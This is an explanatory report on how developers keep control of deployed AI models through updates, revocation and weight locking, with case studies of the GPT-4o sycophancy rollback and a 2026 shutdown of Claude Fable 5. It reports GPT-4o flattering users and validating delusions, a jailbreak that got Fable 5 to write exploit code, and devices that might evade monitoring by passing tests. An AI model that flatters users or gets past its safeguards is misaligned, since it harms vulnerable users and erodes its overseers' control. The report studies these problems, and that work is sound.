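# Keeping deployed AI systems connected to their developer: updates, theft protection and remote control

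## How a deployed AI model stays connected to its developer

A large AI model is a file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine what the model produces in response to an input. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model, whether or not the developer approves. So where the weights are stored determines much of what a company can still see, change or stop after it puts a model on the market.

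A developer's deployed fleet is all the running copies of its models that serve users outside its own research work. A developer link is any technical connection that lets the developer receive reports from those copies, update them, cut them off or lock them. Customers do not always want a link. A hospital or an army, for example, may prefer a copy that nobody outside can watch or alter. Some developers also give away their models' weights and keep no link.

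### The forms of delivery

Google delivers its Gemini family of models in five ways. Most people use Gemini as a hosted model, which runs on Google's servers. The user's question travels there over the internet, and only the answer comes back. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of methods for governing models in use, the large providers grant access by organisation, by project or by the individual key a customer's software uses, and they have established procedures for withdrawing it. OpenAI sorts customers of its programming interface into six tiers by how much they have paid, from nothing up to $1,000.

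A cloud partner can run the model instead. The cloud company Cirrascale announced in April 2026 that it would offer Gemini from its own data centres, according to TechIntelPro's *Cirrascale Brings Gemini On-Premises via Google Distributed Cloud* (2026). Amazon's arrangements are better documented. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to many companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, through its Bedrock service. When a developer delivers a model, AWS copies it into accounts that AWS owns and operates. The developer cannot access those accounts, according to AWS's *Data protection*, so it cannot see the logs, what customers type or what they receive.

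Anthropic still requires human review of how people use Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 through AWS, and AWS does the reviewing. According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers can use the two models only if they agree to let AWS keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days. AWS does not share this material with Anthropic, but customers who want an exemption must request it from Anthropic.

Gemini also runs on machines that customers own. Google Distributed Cloud connected requires one particular Dell server with eight Nvidia AI chips, and Google sends a technician to install the software. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, Google supplies and manages the software, while the customer buys and maintains the hardware and keeps all its data on the premises.

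The weights then sit in a building that Google does not control, so Google protects them by running the model inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor designed to keep code and data secret even from the machine's owner. The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed statement of what software it is running that a remote party can check. These checks need a constant internet connection. According to Google Cloud's *How it works*, the model shuts down if contact with Google fails for more than 30 minutes, and stays down until contact returns.

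An air-gapped network has no connection to the public internet. In August 2025, Google's Gemini was generally available for such networks while the connected version was still in preview, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). The customer hosts and controls the whole air-gapped platform, which, according to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, needs no connection to Google's cloud.

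Administrators carry updates to an isolated platform by hand. Google Cloud's *Update and patch device* describes the steps for its air-gapped appliance. An administrator downloads the package to a laptop, copies it to a USB drive, carries the drive to a machine inside the isolated network and starts the upgrade there. The package comes with a digital signature, a short code that Google computes from the file with a secret key. Google publishes a matching public key, which the administrator can use to confirm that the file came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has altered it since. The administrator runs this check both before and after carrying the drive into the isolated network.

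Many robots work where the internet is slow or absent, so they need a model on board. In July 2026, Google introduced Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, which runs on the robot itself and turns camera images and written instructions into movements (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, 2026). Google built it partly on Gemma, its family of smaller models, and so far gives it only to selected testers (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, 2026). A robot or a car can go for long periods without contact, and any connection it makes may well be to its manufacturer rather than the model's developer. Carmakers, for instance, send signed updates to their vehicles over the air.

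When a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, as Google does with Gemma, it loses its connection to the downloaded copies. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy, and whoever holds that copy can remove the safety mechanisms and pass on the modified model without the developer knowing.

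The loss is also permanent. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote this guidance with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that itself publishes model weights. A developer can release a corrected version of an open model, but it cannot ensure that users will adopt it and cannot roll back all the copies already in circulation, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

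### Four functions of a link

A developer link can serve four functions: reporting, updating, revoking and locking. Many links serve only some of them.

Reporting is when the deployed copies send data, which engineers call telemetry, back to the developer. Telemetry can include whole conversations or only measurements of how the machine is running. For example, in the preview of Gemini for customers' own servers, Google's monitoring service collected operating metrics, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025), while the customer's prompts stayed on site.

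The developer can update the deployed copies of a model by sending new weights, returning them to an earlier version (a rollback), or replacing the filters that screen inputs and outputs. It can also rewrite the system prompt, the instructions placed before every conversation, to change the model's behaviour without retraining. The update channel is the people, keys and software through which a new version reaches the copies.

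Revoking means withdrawing a user's or a copy's permission to run or access the model. It can affect one account or a whole country. Politicians and journalists often speak of a kill switch, a prepared way to stop a model quickly, but the tools they mean vary widely in scope.

Locking prevents the weights from working on unapproved hardware or after a permission expires without being renewed. This kind of permission is called a lease, and Google's 30-minute limit works much like one.

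Developers lock models because revoking access does not stop a thief who already has usable weights. Closing an account only stops a person who reaches the model through somebody else's servers. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026), an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study of AI that runs in devices, notes that revocation can cut a device off from future updates and keys but cannot recall weights that someone has already extracted.

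Who holds each power depends on the form of delivery:

| Form of delivery | Reporting | Updating | Revoking | Locking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the developer | Developer | Developer, for all users at once | Developer, down to a single key | Hardly needed: the weights stay on the developer's servers |
| Hosted by a cloud partner | Partner; on Bedrock the developer sees no prompts or logs | Developer supplies a version, partner installs it | Partner operates access, developer can set conditions | Partner guards the weights on its own servers |
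| Customer's own server, connected | Developer gets operating data, customer keeps the prompts | Developer | Developer; the customer can also switch the machine off | Developer, through attestation |
| Air-gapped network | Customer decides what to pass on | Developer signs, customer installs | Customer; the developer can only withhold later versions | Only what the hardware enforces by itself |
| Car or robot | Usually the manufacturer, when there is contact | Usually the manufacturer, when there is contact | Usually the manufacturer, at the next contact | The device's own hardware, against whoever holds the device |
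| Openly published weights | Nobody | Each user chooses | Nobody | Nobody |

The entries for a customer's own server describe Google's product. A customer that received the weights as an ordinary file, without attestation, would be in almost the same position as a user of open weights, restrained only by a contract. The power to revoke in that row is partly an inference. The machine stops working without regular contact with Google, so Google could in principle stop it by cutting off contact.

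### The case for a link

Developers find some faults only after release. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) starts from this problem and proposes handling a dangerous model much as a security team handles a break-in, by preparing, monitoring, acting, then recovering and following up. The possible corrections range from limiting individual users and how often they can call the model, to removing a capability, to shutting the model down completely. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that a company needs continuous logging and thresholds set in advance to use any of these corrections well. A correction can also hurt the company's business, which O'Brien and colleagues list among the disincentives to making one.

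A developer that stays connected to its model can withdraw a faulty update. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI returned its users to the previous version. It could not do the same for users of gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published later that year and which people download more than three million times a month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) draws this comparison.

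Preventing misuse is another reason to keep the connection. A host can ask customers who they are, watch for abuse and close accounts. Someone who runs downloaded weights can disable any filter that came with them, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have modified specifically to remove safeguards. It is less clear how much revoking access achieves, because open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year in late 2025, according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). A user who loses access can therefore switch to an open model that is only somewhat worse. This limits the protection for capabilities that open models already have, but revoking access can still delay misuse of newer ones until open models catch up.

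An attacker who captures a device can try to extract the model's weights through the debugging ports, or reconstruct them from measurements of the chip's power consumption. If all devices in a fleet run the same model, one theft compromises them all, because the attacker can use the stolen copy to find inputs that will fool the others. According to Oesch and colleagues, a trusted execution environment is most useful here for controlling access, so that a device receives the model, or the key to decrypt it, only after it has passed attestation. They also warn that no single mechanism secures such a device, and that researchers have broken two environments of this kind by abusing the processor's own power controls. After a theft, a link to the remaining devices at least lets the owner replace their keys and software.

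A link to the developer isn't desirable for everyone. Tse and colleagues list what users gain from open weights: sensitive data can stay on the premises, the model works without a reliable internet connection, and users depend less on a few firms. An air-gapped customer gets many of the same benefits but waits longer for repairs.

### Karnofsky's cautious developer

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described a more ambitious use for deployed AI systems. He imagined a company, "Magma", that is close to building AI powerful enough to transform the world, and an international agency that tracks such projects. If Magma succeeds and has good reason to think its systems are safe, the main danger then comes from less careful developers who are not far behind.

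At that point, Karnofsky argued, Magma should spread its safer systems widely by selling them and by partnering with governments and nonprofits. The copies would find and repair security holes that a dangerous AI could otherwise exploit. They would also take business away from the makers of dangerous systems. Magma would search public data and data from its products for signs of dangerous AI activity, so that it could expose the activity and help others obstruct it.

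In the last step, Magma would use the telemetry its model reports to find other people's models, whereas a developer normally uses telemetry to learn about its own. Whether Magma could do this depends on how its model is delivered. It would receive plenty of telemetry from copies on its own servers, but none from copies on a service run as AWS runs Bedrock today, and none from copies on air-gapped networks, where some of the most consequential users are.

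Karnofsky openly stated the scenario's main assumption, that Magma and the agency both mean well and each believes the other does, and called this setup "relatively rosy". The scenario specifies no mechanism for updating the copies after deployment. It comes closest with a speculative aside about AI chips that outsiders could monitor or even shut down. This gap matters because Karnofsky thought the prospects far better if Magma's systems passed their key safety tests at the first attempt. If a fault slipped through those tests, Magma would need a way to update the deployed copies to fix it.

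### How a link can go wrong

Without a well-meaning and competent developer, the link to a deployed model is itself a danger. An attacker may take it over, or the developer may abuse it. Even an honest developer with good security may have more copies of the model than anyone can monitor.

In 2021, hackers gained access to 150,000 live customer cameras from the security company Verkada, along with audio recordings, addresses and customers' wifi credentials. Verkada had neglected basic precautions such as unique passwords and encryption. Oesch and colleagues cite the breach because the cameras ran AI and the weakness was in the network behind them. An attacker who stole the key a company uses to sign its updates could go beyond collecting data and change what the devices do, because every device that trusts the key would accept the attacker's update as genuine.

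Signatures don't protect against a backdoor (a hidden behaviour activated by a secret trigger) inserted into the official release, because the compromised model still carries an authentic signature. Attackers could also exploit locking. Some chips erase their keys when they detect tampering, so an attacker who could set off this response deliberately might shut down a satellite or a heart monitor at the worst moment.

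The risk of a model's owner abusing its control reached the courts in 2026, after the US Department of War (the Pentagon) and Anthropic disagreed over how the military might use Claude. One fear was that Anthropic could switch the model off or tamper with it during a war. Anthropic replied that it has no kill switch, cannot log in to military systems, and can provide updates only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider, according to Wired's *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). The company said in a later filing that it also cannot see what the deployed models do, as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026).

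Under the terms it published as *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI, by contrast, supplies the Pentagon only through the cloud and puts no models on devices in the field, so that it can keep running and updating its own classifiers, the programs that screen for forbidden uses such as mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI presents this continuing control as a protection, but a general might see it as the same dependence that the Pentagon feared from Anthropic. Both can be right, because a developer that can enforce limits on a customer can also fail that customer.

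Large numbers of deployments are a problem even when nobody intends harm. Hosts can see little of what customers do with their models downstream, as Tse and colleagues concede when comparing hosted models with open release. Devices are even harder to monitor because an attestation shows a device's state at only one moment. Proof that a device stores the right model does not establish that it used that model for a later decision. The owner can send test inputs with known answers and look for devices that respond wrongly, but a finite set of tests can miss the input that triggers a wrong response, and a compromised device may detect the tests and pass them.

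If the owner spots something odd in one copy among thousands, cutting it off may be the wrong response. Oesch and colleagues judge that quarantining a healthy drone or interrupting a working heart monitor can do as much harm as an attack. They want fleet owners to weigh false alarms against missed detections in advance, and to decide what a device may keep doing while nobody can reach it.

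## One update for every user: the GPT-4o change of April 2025

OpenAI hosts the model behind its chatbot, ChatGPT, so it can change the model for everyone at once, and users usually cannot decline. In late April 2025, OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short OpenAI notice from 29 April, reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI published a longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

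### How the fault got in

OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024. For each update, engineers take a pre-trained model, train it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals may measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe or whether users like it. Their relative weights shape the resulting model.

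The April update combined several changes, meant partly to make better use of memory, fresher data and users' feedback. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone, but OpenAI concluded that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The thumbs data probably made the flattery worse, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Researchers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

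Before release, OpenAI tested the update with offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions), safety evaluations, hands-on trials by its own experts and an A/B test, in which a small share of users receives the new version and their reactions are compared with everyone else's. The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, adds that staff called this version "HH" and that users in the trial were more likely to come back to it every day.

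The experts were less happy. OpenAI said that some of them felt the behaviour was slightly off but worried more about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. But employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI overrode a specific warning, not just vague unease. In both accounts, the company launched because the users' numbers were good.

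OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance but had not yet made that work part of the process. Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. The A/B test was not a substitute because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and stated preferences, the same sort of evidence that had skewed the training, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on it.

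### Out in a day, back in a day

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Users complained almost at once, and OpenAI spent the weekend monitoring their feedback and its usage data. By Sunday it had decided to withdraw the model. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it said quickly removed much of the harm. An insider acting without authority could change the prompt just as quickly. On Monday 28 April the company began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. On Tuesday the chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that free users had the old version back and paying subscribers would follow, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025).

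The rollback took about as long as the rollout because in both cases the servers load a different set of weights and use it for every user's next message. A central update therefore spreads a fault as fast as it corrects one. The most important delay is the time before anybody orders the correction, which here was about three days. A rollback also cannot undo what users have already done, such as acting on the model's bad advice on the Saturday.

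OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which staff called "GG" and which had problems of its own. After the rollback, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because a still older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. They also report that the excessive validation lasted through the spring and summer, long after OpenAI withdrew HH. The cases don't establish which version did what, but they are a good reason to doubt that the rollback ended the problem.

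### The 2023 plan for correcting deployed models

O'Brien and colleagues published their four-stage "deployment corrections" framework in September 2023, when very little public work existed on what a developer should do after release. They were thinking of catastrophes, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen, so a flattering chatbot is a mild test of the framework. But they did warn that small updates to a deployed model, like the one to GPT-4o, could carry risks if the developer did not assess each one before release.

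In the preparation stage, a developer works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds that will trigger a correction, decides who may order one, and agrees fallbacks with customers who cannot do without the service. OpenAI controlled all access to the model and had an earlier version ready to load, but it had no threshold for sycophancy, and the staff who disliked HH could not stop it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer might share the authority to halt a model among several people, and cite the cord on Toyota's production line that any worker can pull.

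The case challenges the framework most on monitoring. In one of its worked scenarios, access shuts down automatically for most customers when users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. A shutdown rule like that might well not have been triggered in April 2025, since users in the trial had preferred the faulty model. The framework also tells developers to follow the news and social media, and complaints there helped expose HH. According to the Times, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress.

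OpenAI carried out its response well. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment, which limits the damage, from remediation, which removes the cause. The new system prompt contained the problem overnight, and the rollback took the faulty weights out of service. Engineers still had to fix the reward signals later, in training.

For recovery, O'Brien and colleagues recommend testing a model thoroughly before it returns, notifying customers and reviewing why earlier checks failed. OpenAI published its review within a week of starting the rollback. But O'Brien and colleagues had also noted that an earlier version may share the fault, in which case the developer may have to withdraw that one too. OpenAI knew that GG was sycophantic and kept it. Their framework is useful to a company that has recognised a danger and wants to act on it, but less useful to one that has to choose between a known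 fault and a better score in mathematics.

### Whether the lesson held

OpenAI promised several changes to its release process. It would treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B test results looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy and, for some updates, an early trial with volunteers. It would also announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had expected the April change to go mostly unnoticed and had said little about it in the release notes.

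Developers' own post-mortems since then allow a rough check:

| Fault | What the developer had changed | Live from | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users | Reward signals in training | 24 April 2025 | 28–29 April 2025 |
| Claude requests reach the wrong servers | Routing between servers | 5 August 2025 | From 4 September 2025 |
| ChatGPT keeps mentioning goblins | Reward signal for one personality | GPT-5.1, November 2025 | Personality withdrawn in March 2026 |
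| Claude Code reasons less by default | Default setting | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 |
| Claude Code forgets its own reasoning | Handling of idle sessions | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 |
| Claude Code writes worse code | System prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 |

The routing error was one of three faults in Anthropic's servers that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, while the models themselves stayed the same. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Then a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its machines raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic releases changes to small groups first, but its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules protect users, but they also slowed the diagnosis by keeping engineers from reading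 most of the conversations in which the fault had appeared, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Anthropic had finished correcting the routing on its own platforms and on Google's cloud while it was still rolling out the fix to Amazon's Bedrock.

Something similar happened in spring 2026 to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and told the model in the system prompt to keep its final answers under about 100 words. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that weeks of internal testing found no problems with the word limit. A broader set of tests, run only after users complained, showed a 3% drop. InfoQ (2026) notes that many employees had been using a different build from the public's. One user, Stella Laurenzo,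 had documented the decline from 6,852 of the tool's session files. Anthropic promised to test every system prompt change more broadly, and to release any change that might make the model less intelligent gradually and after a waiting period.

A later, harmless quirk in OpenAI's models had a similar origin to the flattery. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, from GPT-5.1 onward, the models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often, and that no test revealed the habit as it developed. A reward signal for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured metaphors about such creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality accounted for 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to the other personalities. OpenAI again used the system prompt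 to correct the behaviour. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the prompt for GPT-5.5 in the coding tool Codex included two instructions not to mention goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they were relevant.

OpenAI seems to have learned the specific lesson, since GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. But the general problem persisted at both OpenAI and Anthropic, because each new fault was of a kind that the existing tests did not measure. In both of Anthropic's cases, users noticed the faults before tests detected them. Post-mortems are a skewed sample, because they cover faults that reached users, and nobody publishes one about a bad update that a new test stopped.

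### Taking GPT-4o away

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and by the end of August OpenAI had restored the model for paying subscribers. According to OpenAI (2026), some of these subscribers had said they needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

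Users depended on the model both emotionally and for work. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the protest and found emotional attachment in 27% of them. Other users wrote that they had spent months learning the model's quirks and building work routines around its answers before it was withdrawn without notice. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Among those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. The posts came from 6,270 accounts of people who had joined a campaign, and Wu used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort them, so the percentages are better read as a list of motives than as a survey of ChatGPT's users.

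Some researchers regard the attachment itself as a safety problem. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of successive GPT models, cites a warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. The researchers interpret the protest as grief rather than a rational judgement about lost capability. That doesn't describe the whole movement, since many posts concerned work, rights or missing substitutes. The warning is better supported, because psychiatrists at Stanford and the organisation Common Sense Media compared the two models in October 2025 and found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems. The users who objected had therefore asked for, and got back, the less safe model.

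OpenAI could still remove GPT-4o, but doing so now risked losing users. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer model was not connecting with users, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. O'Brien and colleagues had predicted this difficulty. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta took down its science model Galactica after three days, before anyone had come to rely on either. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days. Nobody was calling it catastrophic, so the episode doesn't show what OpenAI would do about a popular model that was. It does suggest that OpenAI would remove such a model only if the evidence of danger were strong and the company were willing to lose customers.

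OpenAI's second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o succeeded. On 29 January 2026 it announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and it kept to that date even though posting under the hashtag reached its highest level in Wu's data. By then newer models let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm, and only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure somewhat understates demand, since free users could no longer choose the model, and 0.1% of the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in late 2025 would still be 800,000. Business and education customers could keep GPT-4o until 3 April inside custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular job. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, those custom GPTs then moved automatically to the nearest newer model. User dependence had delayed the withdrawal by about six months, and OpenAI spent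 part of that time building substitutes.

### Silent updates and fixed versions

Customers who build software on a model have a different complaint about central updates. Their programs rely on the model answering in a certain form and style, so an update that improves the model for most people can break those programs. If the developer doesn't announce the change, customers may spend days looking for the fault in their own code. Ordinary ChatGPT users can also find the model changed. In September 2025 Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of an emotional or sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had selected.

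Developers usually let customers avoid such updates by offering fixed, dated versions. A customer of OpenAI's programming interface who requests gpt-4o-2024-11-20 keeps getting the November 2024 version, and so would not have received the flattering update. OpenAI also offered a moving version, chatgpt-4o-latest, which followed the model in ChatGPT. In March 2025 OpenAI planned to bring that version's improvements into a dated one, but Wu found that it still had not done so by August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company removed the moving version in February 2026 after three months' notice. Customers therefore cannot request a fixed version of the later GPT-4o that the protesters wanted back.

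Fixed versions also expire. OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three months' for specialised variants, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to move faster. It advises customers to run typical requests through the old and new models and compare the results before switching. The last two dated versions of GPT-4o will shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI told customers on 14 October 2026, three months ahead, and its policy page does not explain why they got less than six months' notice. Some customers may be able to keep a model running past its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity. Organisations that use ChatGPT can switch on certain older models for a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

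Pinning a dated version of a model does not guarantee that its behavior stays the same. Anthropic's server faults of 2025 changed the answers of models whose weights had not changed, because routing, compilers and other software around a model affect its output. Pinning also works against the main safety benefit of a hosted model. A customer who stays on an old version misses good updates as well as bad ones, and if a serious flaw turns up in a whole family of models, the developer has to correct every dated version it still serves or cut off the customers who rely on them. Under its safety exception, OpenAI reserves the right to cut customers off at short notice.

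## A worldwide switch-off by government order: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its newest and most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all customers worldwide in a single evening. The US government had forbidden it to let foreign nationals use them, and Anthropic could find no way to comply without switching them off for Americans too. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, 19 days later.

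### Three days on the market

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, the public version, classifiers flag requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and requests that look like attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead. Anthropic lifted some of the safeguards in Mythos 5 and gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Anthropic warned in its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, that it probably could not rule out every jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past the safeguards. It hoped to make the worst ones slow and expensive enough to catch.

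Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and sells its models through Bedrock. On the night of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about the findings, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

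Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. Washington time, a source at the company told Axios, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not describe. Anthropic left them running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

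Anthropic cannot enter the accounts in which Amazon runs its models, so it had to ask Amazon to act. At 9:26 p.m. Amazon told Bedrock customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke both models for all users in all regions, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). So Amazon, which had raised the alarm, also carried out part of the shutdown. Using a European data centre did not protect customers, because the government had addressed its order to Anthropic, whose request covered every region.

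### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

The government ordered Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that this was not an order for a general shutdown. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

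Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have solved this, because it would have left a French engineer in Boston with unlawful access and needlessly cut off an American in Paris. Company accounts are no easier to sort. For example, Legion LegalTech, an American customer that later sued over the order, employs developers who work from Canada.

Anthropic had other ways to restrict access selectively, but none matched the distinction the government had drawn. It could withdraw two models and leave its other Claude models running, it was already keeping its most advanced models from users in hostile countries, and, like other large providers, it could close individual accounts. Control of the servers is enough to stop a hosted model for everyone, but to stop it for only some people, a developer also needs the right facts about its users, collected before the order arrives. A company that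 lacks those facts and faces criminal penalties will probably stop the model for everyone.

The government made its first concession on 26 June, when Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Anthropic could start restoring access immediately because it now had to know only which organisation an account belonged to, which it already did, and not the user's nationality.

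*The Fable Fiasco*, by the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment with serial numbers that inspectors can trace. But a hosted model also has a chokepoint, because every request passes through servers run by the developer or its partner. That is why the shutdown took less than five hours. The only thing missing was a way to sort users by nationality at that point, and companies may now build one. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider internal controls on users' nationality. If developers follow that advice, a future order could cut off foreigners while Americans keep their access. This would do less damage overall, but American customers would no longer share foreigners'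 interest in getting the model back.

### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Officials gave several reasons for the order. In his letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would get hold of the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, stressed the jailbreak, saying that it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Another official said the model had to stay locked, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its national security systems, as first reported in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

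These reasons call for different remedies. Fear of foreign spies could justify a ban on foreign users, but hardly one that includes Canadians and Britons. If a safeguard is broken, the remedy is to repair it. A government that wants time to patch its own systems would want the model offline for everyone, including Americans.

Anthropic disputed the danger itself. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the evening of the shutdown, said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. When Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same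 demonstration of how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic had an interest in these results, but others agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions defenders normally ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. According to Christakis in *The Anthropic episode*, the New York Times reported that some of the officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading. If Kimi K2.7 can do the same work, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop a foreign intelligence service from doing it.

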